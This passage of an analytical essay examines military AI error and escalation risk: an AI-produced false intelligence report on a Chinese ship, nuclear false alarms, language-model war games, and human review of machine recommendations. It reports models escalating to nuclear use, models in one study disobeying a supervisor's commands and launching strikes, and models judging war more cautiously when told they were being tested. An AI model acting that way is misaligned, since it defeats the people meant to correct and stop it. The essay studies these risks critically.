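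None of these mistakes led to a wider war, but the reasons differed. Iran was exhausted after eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire two weeks after losing the airliner. It took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. The Patriots had shot down aircraft from their own side, one British and one American, so neither government had any reason to retaliate. Pakistan had lost no lives, was not in a crisis with India, and could see that no other missiles were following.

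In each case the injured side also had days to respond, and Schelling's distinction between accidents and decisions is most reassuring when there is that much time. India's accident would have been more dangerous during an exchange of air strikes like the one between India and Pakistan in 2019.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, describes a more recent case in which American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI error. It happened in the spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the American military had wrongly identified the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

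Special Operations Command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence on the ship's manifest, and an analyst at the command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used the chatbot again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

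Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped to produce it, and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false".

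CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew about the error before sending the report. Its headline exaggerates by referring to nuclear arms on board, when the false report described components.

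The claim that the episode almost started a war is also one source's opinion. Officials could have recalled the aircraft by radio, and even if a team had boarded the ship, it could have searched, found nothing and left. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none, and China protested angrily but did not fight. The risk in 2026 was that the crew would resist or a Chinese warship would intervene, and someone would then shoot.

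The correction came late, though there was probably time to make it earlier. In June 1980, SAC's officers could compare a strange message with data straight from the sensors, whereas the officials who received the ship report had a finished document whose familiar format hid the step that had gone wrong. CNN's sources don't appear to have said what prompted the check. If it was a review required before every boarding, the safeguards worked, but if somebody merely had a doubt, the next false report might get through.

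Other errors of this kind may have gone unnoticed. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites one source who said that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, which have no single set of rules for using AI. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* mentions pressure on analysts to work faster and younger analysts who trust the tools too readily.

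### The school in Minab

Nobody caught the error behind the strike on the elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026. Agahi reports more than 150 dead. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article arguing for legal limits on AI warfare systems, gives a casualty figure of nearly 200 children and teachers but cites no source.

Hehir notes that most of the blame has fallen on human error and connects the strike with faulty intelligence that people acted on too quickly. The article also describes the danger of outdated targeting data. If a database still lists a building as military after it has become a school, software that selects targets from that list will repeat the mistake even if the software works perfectly. People may have months or years to correct the entry, but they get no warning that it is wrong, whereas a missile alarm at least prompts someone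 to ask whether it is real.

American officials have confirmed that AI helped with air strikes in Iran, but they have not disclosed whether it helped choose this target. The strike is therefore good evidence that acting on outdated or faulty information can kill many people, but weak evidence about AI. Better disclosure might not settle the question. When asked about earlier strikes in Iraq, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

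Hehir also argues that the war moved too fast for people to check targets. The United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, or about 1,000 a day. Spending an hour checking each one would take about 125 analysts working eight-hour days. A large military could probably find that many people, so the number of targets alone doesn't explain why it would skip such a check.

### Learning from disasters that did not happen

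All five nuclear false alarms in the table ended without a launch, but they are not a fair sample. If one had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no one left to record it. Survivors would see a perfect record whether crews catch 99% of serious alarms or only half of them. This problem is smaller for limited disasters. Historians would know about a single mistaken nuclear strike, so the fact that none has happened is some evidence that people usually catch these errors.

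Five cases would prove little even if the sample were fair. Crews who caught only 55% of serious alarms would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time, so the record can't rule out a success rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level. The 147 display conferences about possible threats add little evidence, because few of those signals were convincing enough to test anyone's judgment.

The list of known incidents is also incomplete. On May 28, 1980, displays at two command posts briefly showed thousands of missiles, and the public did not learn of it until the National Security Archive published a memorandum in 2012. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers, although its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. Incidents that remain secret could include narrow escapes, but also hundreds of errors that somebody corrected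 in seconds.

The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 also happened in peacetime. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* asks what would have happened if the faulty chip had failed during the Cuban missile crisis, or just as the Soviet Union tested a missile. The Soviet Union was then testing 50 to 60 missiles a year, so the chance of a launch during the 33-minute alarm on June 3 was only about 1 in 300. A crisis is more worrying because it could last for weeks and would make officers more willing to believe an alarm.

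This record is hard to apply to faster weapons. The warning crews had several minutes to check the alarm against separate sensors, and no weapon would fire without a person's order. The Tornado's crew died after a decision that took about a minute and was based mainly on a machine's mistaken classification. A system that responds to a cyberattack within milliseconds would leave people less time than they had in any of these cases.

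Corrected errors can reasonably make one person more worried and another less. Suppose two people learn that a warning system produced ten serious false alarms in ten years, and that crews caught them all. The first had expected only one alarm in that time and thought crews would miss 1 in 100, which gives a 0.1% risk of disaster a year. Ten successes might lower the estimated miss rate to 1 in 110, but alarms were ten times as common as expected, so the estimated risk rises to about 0.9% a year. The second had expected an alarm every year and guessed that crews would miss half of them, which gives a 50% risk a year. Ten successes might lower the estimated miss rate to 1 in 12 and the risk to about 8% a year, which is still about nine times the first person's new estimate.

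## What war games show about escalation by machines

No government has yet faced a crisis in which automated forces on both sides could act faster than people, so researchers study such crises through war games. People or programs play rival governments in a fictional crisis, and the researchers record their choices. The results depend heavily on the rules, so readers can learn little about irreversible failures from a game unless they know whether its players could take back an action, negotiate or pause.

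### Games played by people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND Corporation game set in a future East Asian conflict with many autonomous weapons. People playing the governments chose how much freedom to give their machines and used that choice to signal resolve, much as a house buyer in Schelling's example gains by giving up the freedom to raise an offer. The machines' speed then led to escalation that no player had intended. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

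The game supports the flash-war argument only weakly, because it was a single exploratory exercise with no real autonomous weapons. People had to decide how the imaginary ones would behave. If the designers expected fast machines to cause trouble, the game could easily have reproduced their expectations.

In early 2023, CSIS ran a more controlled set of crisis simulations with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI, but this had no observable effect on their general strategy, which combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This suggests that knowing about a rival's AI doesn't by itself make experienced people reckless. However, the players only read about the AI in a briefing, so the simulations didn't show what happens when a machine acts before people can.

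Automation may make restraint easier. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran war games in which national security professionals responded to an opponent shooting down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players responded more mildly to the loss of a drone, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. When nobody has died, leaders feel less anger and face less pressure for revenge, and they can replace the machine.

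The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) applies this reasoning to June 20, 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. Donald Trump said afterwards that he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The drone carried no crew, which gave him a reason to call off the strike while there was still time.

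Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that drones may lead leaders to use force more often because no pilots are at risk. In Vercesi's account of a 2026 talk, *The Remote Revolution*, he calls this the moral hazard effect. Suppose that losing a drone is one-fifth as likely to start a war as losing a crewed aircraft. If leaders then send drones on six times as many equally risky missions, the total risk of war is 20% higher than with crewed aircraft.

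The drones in these games also had remote pilots. Lin-Greenberg varied whether the victim lost a crew, not whether a machine had decided to attack. If an autonomous weapon sinks a crewed ship by mistake, the other side has deaths to avenge even though the attacker put none of its own people at risk.

### Early tests of language models

A language model can play hundreds of games in the time a group of experts needs for one. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from waiting or opening peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Five models each played ten games in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack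 or no crisis.

All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, so its results are the least useful for judging the models that companies offer to customers. The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) later adapted the design to measure legal and moral harm.

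*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a war game. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and language models simulated the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the players as pacifists or sociopaths made little difference to the models' choices. This suggests that the models were poor at imagining how different people would argue, which is much of what a real team does.

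### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, gives the most detailed account of language models in a simulated crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

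The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. In 95% of the games a player used a tactical nuclear weapon (one aimed at a military target), and in 76% a player threatened a nuclear attack on cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions that threatened or used nuclear weapons.

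Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, the mildest of them a symbolic gesture, but no model ever chose one. Models did sometimes become less violent, and in 6.9% of their choices they returned all their forces to where they had started.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. A losing player has less reason to wait on the last turn, because there will be no later chance to act. However, the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

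Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. That side could explain itself in a public statement, but the opponent couldn't check the explanation. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and several tactical strikes in the other.

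### What the rules rewarded

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the simulation's accidents could only make matters worse. The 21 games had 46 accidents. A real order may also fail because a crew refuses it or a radio breaks, but nothing in the simulation made an action milder. In the two wars that began by accident, the game ended before GPT-5.2 could explain or correct anything. The rules allowed no time for correction, so those wars are no evidence that the model would have failed to correct the accidents if given time.

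The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough gain won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded more. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another that inaction would look like weakness.

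These rules explain much of the models' behavior, but not all of it. In one game, Claude was told that an enemy strike might be hours away, but it began by returning its forces to their starting positions because its intelligence had serious gaps. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a dispute that tested its alliances, and went no further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Under the same rules, other pairs of models escalated to threatening cities with nuclear weapons.

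In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games played only by models provide data about models rather than about human crises. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the texts they are trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but relatively few discuss how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing what a model is trained on.

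### Later models and simpler questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with single questions. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered 9,514 prompts five times each, giving about 380,000 answers. In the prompts about escalation, the models advised a nuclear-armed state, choosing whether it should threaten or use conventional or nuclear force, or not escalate. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%.

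Those figures look much less alarming than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. By the LessWrong essay's calculation, even the most aggressive of Payne's models used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves. If every move carried an 11% chance, 97% of games would include nuclear use, close to the 95% he reported. This is only a rough comparison because moves in a game affect each other, but it shows how a model that seldom recommends a strike could still be dangerous in a long crisis.

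The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and on 24% of these prompts the same model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies. There was no human comparison, so it is unknown how consistent experts would be on the same questions.

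Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the final turn of a contest. The rival could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore don't reflect such refusals, a kind of restraint that a real adviser might show.

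Models may also behave better when the prompt indicates that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Across 12,800 ratings, adding a sentence that said they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. A military that relied on such a test might buy a model that was less cautious in a command post than it had been in testing.

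### Whether players could stop

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the effect of communication more directly. Four models played 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing on every turn, and any attack ended the game. Two-player games ended in war 65% of the time. When players could exchange non-binding messages, the figure fell to 42.5%. When players knew the game had a fixed limit of ten turns, it was 100%, which fits the effect of deadlines in Payne's games.

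Most of the wars without a known deadline began on the first turn, though, before players had seen any of each other's messages. The messages themselves therefore can't explain why fewer players attacked at the start. The prospect of talking later, or simply the different instructions, must have been most of the reason.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four non-nuclear simulations, three of which had a second round. Depending on the model, 25–54% of choices matched the students' in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crises developed, and severity increased most for Gemini and Claude. The students were not experienced decision-makers, so a model that chose differently was not necessarily wrong.

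The table shows what each set of rules allowed.

| Study | Taking back an action | Negotiating | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | No, but a country could change course the next day | Messages and peace talks | A country could wait |
| Payne | No, even after an accident | Public statements and ceasefire proposals | A side could stand down, but might lose territory |
| Jensen and colleagues | No, each crisis had one decision | No | A model could choose not to escalate |
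| Touchent | No, the game was on its last turn | No | A model could pass |
| Chupilkin's attack games | No, any attack ended the game | Messages, in one version | A player could do nothing |
| Solopova and colleagues | No, but most games had a second round | Diplomatic actions from a fixed list | Only if the list offered it |

None of these games had a rule that halted both sides while they checked what had happened, as an exchange halted every futures trader at once in 2010. A player could only hold back alone. The games were also played in turns, and the program waited for every answer. They can show that models choose to escalate, but not that escalation becomes too fast for people to stop, because no person was trying to stop it.

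### Advice and authority

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. His simulation, though, carried out whatever the models chose, without a general who could ask for more evidence, an ally who could object or a crew who could refuse. Neither models nor human players lose anything when an imaginary city is destroyed, but human players may bring professional habits and fears that they would also have in a real crisis.

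A commander who only wants advice can manage a model's inconsistency if there is time, by asking the same question five times and taking disagreement as a reason to look harder. A machine with authority to fire may act on its first answer. Advice is harder to judge when a dangerous recommendation sounds reasonable. Solopova and colleagues found that models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices became more severe. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland in which one model reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies. The model justified coercion in the language of law and institutions, so a reader checking only for false statements would have missed the danger.

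A model with authority may also disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 models as autonomous agents. Some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Such disobedience is more relevant to irreversible failure than a bad recommendation, because the person who was supposed to stop the action no longer can. However, the orders and weapons were simulated, and a real launcher could require a physical key that no model controls.

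The LessWrong essay suggests letting AI veto a nuclear escalation but never begin one. The AI's mistakes would then delay an attack rather than cause one. Supporters of assured retaliation would object that an enemy could exploit the veto, and none of these games tested this.

### An experiment that could separate the positions

A more useful game would put experienced people in charge of a force and give them a convincing false alarm. The researchers would randomly vary three things:

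- **Control:** people choose every action, approve a machine's recommendation, or have to stop a machine that is already acting.
- **Time:** the correction window lasts ten seconds, ten minutes or an hour.
- **Means of stopping:** each side can halt only its own forces, or both can agree to a joint pause that a referee enforces.

Some teams would know that their forces could survive an attack and retaliate. The researchers would record how often a false alarm led to an irreversible action, and how often the opponent then struck back. The games would also need to include some real attacks, because otherwise a team that never fired would get a perfect score.

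Critics of automation should expect machine-controlled teams to do much worse as the time available shrinks, and a joint pause to help more than separate off switches. Sceptics should expect people to catch nearly all the errors, and opponents to hold back after the few that people miss. Supporters of assured retaliation should expect teams that have it to wait longer and make fewer mistaken attacks, without provoking more deliberate ones.

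Such an experiment would be expensive. Researchers would need about 140 games for each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in uncorrected errors from 5% to 15% at the usual 95% confidence level. Language models could reduce the cost by playing the opponent, if researchers first checked them against human opponents, but people would still have to play the side with the power to stop.

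## Whether a human decision-maker catches the machine's error

Governments often answer worries about machine error by promising that a person will approve every important decision. That person can correct a mistake only if they can tell something is wrong and are free to act on it. In practice, this takes five things.

| What the reviewer needs | What that means | How approval can exist only on paper |
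|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Some evidence that did not come through the machine | An officer sees only the machine's summary |
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence before the point of commitment | An officer has a few seconds for each case |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and of how the machine tends to fail | An operator knows which button to press, but not why the warning appeared |
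| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the action | Another officer can approve it instead, or there is no other plan |
| No penalty for delay | Asking for another check does the officer no harm | Commanders judge officers by how many targets they approve |

A reviewer needs all five at once. If each were independently present in 80% of cases, all five would be present in only about a third of cases.

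Even a head of state can have the authority to refuse a plan but no alternative to it. In 1914 the German Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals told him that changing the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos, as Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* recounts. CNAS (2026) notes that the crews behind the 2003 Patriot shootdowns were in the loop, but that automation was part of the reason they didn't understand how the system worked.

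Approval records can reveal some of these failures. Suppose software wrongly recommends a strike in 10% of cases, and officers approve 99.5% of its recommendations. Even if every refusal was correct, the officers caught only one error in 20.

### Danzig's objection

Richard Danzig, a former American Secretary of the Navy, calls the benefit of keeping humans in the loop "little and declining" in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). One reason, according to the Breaking Defense article based partly on an interview with him, is that most pilots, ship captains and missile crews no longer see the enemy. They see what computers have collected, sorted and combined, and a person who gets all the data for a decision from a machine is not an independent check on it.

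The article describes a hypothetical cybersecurity program that attributes a North Korean attack on the American power grid to Russia. A person still decides whether to retaliate, but any retaliation would hit the wrong country.

Suppose an officer sees only the words "attack, 95% confidence". The display looks the same whether the machine is right or wrong, so the officer will approve correct and mistaken alarms at the same rate. Rejecting a fifth of the alarms at random would prevent a fifth of the mistaken responses, but also a fifth of the responses to real attacks. Giving the officer more time with the same display would not help.

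Danzig's objection is less convincing when people know things they did not learn from the screen. The Soviet duty officer in 1983 had adjusted his satellite system's software himself and knew it was unreliable. People can also notice absurd outputs, such as the random missile counts of June 1980. That may be getting harder. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), today's AI errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures.

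AI can also make it harder to find out where a claim came from. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, on the false report about the Chinese ship. Schneider says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research centre, also warns that if a system takes in its own earlier outputs as evidence, it will reinforce its own assumptions and spread its errors.

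A second check helps only if it uses information the first did not. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, the software company Palantir changed its Maven targeting system so that it would review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The extra review could catch an outdated entry if the system compares it with a recent photograph, but not if it only rereads the entry.

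NTI (2025), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, raised a similar concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient in nuclear forces, because new technology can make the information people rely on less trustworthy.

### Experiments on trusting a machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, which surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to tell from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

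In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep or change their original answer. The instructions described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI on a scale from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. According to their statistical model, people with no background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

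The 16% figure is somewhat uncertain because nobody scored above 0.86. At that score, the published equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a little knowledge increases reliance on AI than that experts rely on it less than beginners do. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

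Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the survey respondents.

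The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the matched public sample changed answers at almost the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human mattered little to the cadets. These results suggest that military training can help, although the cadets were volunteers and the two surveys were three years apart.

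Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. It would mean that people distrust machines far more often than they overtrust them. However, the number of trials is what one would expect if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice, so the figure seems to count people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

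In one respect, these experiments made the machine's errors easier to catch than they might be in a real command post. Participants could see the aircraft themselves, and they gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. An officer who sees the machine's conclusion first, and has no picture of the aircraft, has less to check it against.

The machine in the experiments was also wrong often, which may have kept people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore review a more accurate machine less carefully. Suppose a machine errs once in 100 decisions and its reviewers miss 10% of the errors. One decision in 1,000 is then an uncorrected error. If the machine is improved to err a tenth as often, but its reviewers now miss half the errors, uncorrected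 errors fall only to one in 2,000 decisions.

Less is known about presidents and senior commanders. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, theorizes that leaders who think flexibly and in probabilities will treat a machine's advice differently from leaders committed to a doctrine. This theory is hard to test on the leaders themselves.

### The dispute over Lavender

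In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) notes that the report's sources are all unnamed and that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

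The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. In a statement to *The Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful.

If the anonymous account is accurate, the review was close to worthless, because checking that a target is male would not catch a man who had been misidentified. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites *+972*'s claim that the army tolerated a misidentification rate of about 10%. On a list of 37,000 men, the number the magazine's sources gave, that would be 3,700 people.

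Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that both accounts may be partly true, with Israel describing how its procedures should work and the sources describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The army announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to review targets at any one time.

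Those numbers don't support the 20-second claim, because ten lawyers reviewing 36 targets an hour could spend nearly 17 minutes on each. A former military lawyer also replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that outsiders should be wary of anonymous sources. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before attacking, a threshold that people had set.

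The public evidence doesn't establish how long a typical review took. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the remedy is a stricter standard of proof rather than more time for each analyst. Either way, much of the hurry may have been a choice. Elliott argues that many of the targets were not urgent, because Israel had no troops in Gaza at first and the main immediate threat came from rockets. Unlike a ship's captain with a missile approaching, an officer approving an attack on a house can often wait an hour for better information.

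### Whether AI gives leaders more time

AI could also help people catch errors. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) describes a debate in which the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves the president one minute less to decide. Software that analyses the data faster would leave more time for the decision. Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) includes the same argument, but says that more people expect AI to make nuclear crises worse.

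Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, repeated his point about the lack of training data. He added that the software might work well for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, after people had learned to trust it.

That is a strong objection to software that assesses whether a country is under attack, but a weaker one to software that only rules out false alarms. Agahi describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the U.S. Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. Engineers can test it on missile tests and past false alarms. Other software could look for odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. Messmer notes that a program built on fixed rules gives the same answer every time, while a neural network's reasoning is hard to follow, so officers would find a rule-based filter easier to check.

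In the earlier example, a warning system produces 1,000 false alarms for every 10 real ones. A filter that removed 90% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones would raise the chance that an alarm is real from about 1% to 9%, and officers would have about a tenth as many alarms to examine. But engineers can't be sure that the filter would remove only 1% of the real alarms, because an enemy could design an attack to look like something else.

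Critics reply that militaries will use up whatever time they save. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that the trends in military AI are working against the pause that allowed the Soviet officer to doubt his alarm in 1983. The time left for a decision is

time until the deadline − time to analyse − time to send the order.

Suppose these are 25, 10 and 5 minutes, which leaves the leader 10 to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 4 minutes, the leader has 16. If a rival then deploys faster missiles that shorten the deadline to 15 minutes, the leader has only 6, fewer than the original 10. Without AI, the leader would have none. AI is to blame for the lost time only if it caused the shorter deadline, for example by prompting the rival to build faster missiles.

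The critics' reply is much stronger for ordinary targeting, where commanders often set their own pace. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit using Maven that needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of over 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders could have assigned some of the freed staff to check targets. In the war with Iran, information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time, so much of the time saved evidently went into more strikes.

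In missile warning, the benefit is still mostly hypothetical. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority in its adoption of AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Extra minutes might not improve a decision anyway, because a president who also receives more briefings may have no more time to think. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

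### When people depart from procedure

The political scientist Nathan Orlando defends human judgment on different grounds in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*. According to RTVI's Russian-language summary, *Американский Think Tank*, he argues that human doubt, fear and caution make deterrence more stable, and that people have prevented nuclear war by using common sense instead of following instructions. He cites the false alarms of 1960 and 1983, when a machine that always followed procedure would not have hesitated.

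People also depart from procedure with bad results, as the Indian officers did before their missile flew into Pakistan in 2022. The crew of the *Vincennes* discounted correct data from their combat system and shot down an airliner. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Paul, 2026) says that in the Cuban missile crisis, misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear states close to catastrophe. A history of narrow escapes will naturally include many people whose doubts turned out to be right.

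Letting people overrule a machine can increase the number of errors. Suppose a machine gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and an officer catches 90 of the wrong ones but also overrules 2% of the right ones. The officer leaves 10 errors and adds 198, which raises the total from 100 to 208.

However, wrongly holding fire is often less serious than wrongly firing, because the officer can still shoot later. In Orlando's examples, people held back when a machine indicated an attack, whereas the *Vincennes* crew fired when the machine's data should have stopped them. His argument therefore supports letting people hold fire despite a machine's warning, but it doesn't support letting them attack when the machine's data indicate they shouldn't.

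Even that limited freedom has a drawback, because an enemy might gamble that the people in charge will hesitate. Orlando opposes letting AI decide on a launch, but also writes that attackers are less likely to strike if they suspect retaliation would be automatic.

### Which kinds of review can work

A person who has a few seconds to approve a machine's summary is unlikely to catch its mistakes, and a second person looking at the same summary helps little. Longer explanations from the machine may not help either. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make people check the answer for themselves.

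Review is much more promising when an officer can look at separate evidence, has minutes rather than seconds, and can delay the action without someone else's approval. Missile-warning officers meet the first condition when they compare a computer's message with direct sensor data. Asking officers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's would also help, if there is time for both.

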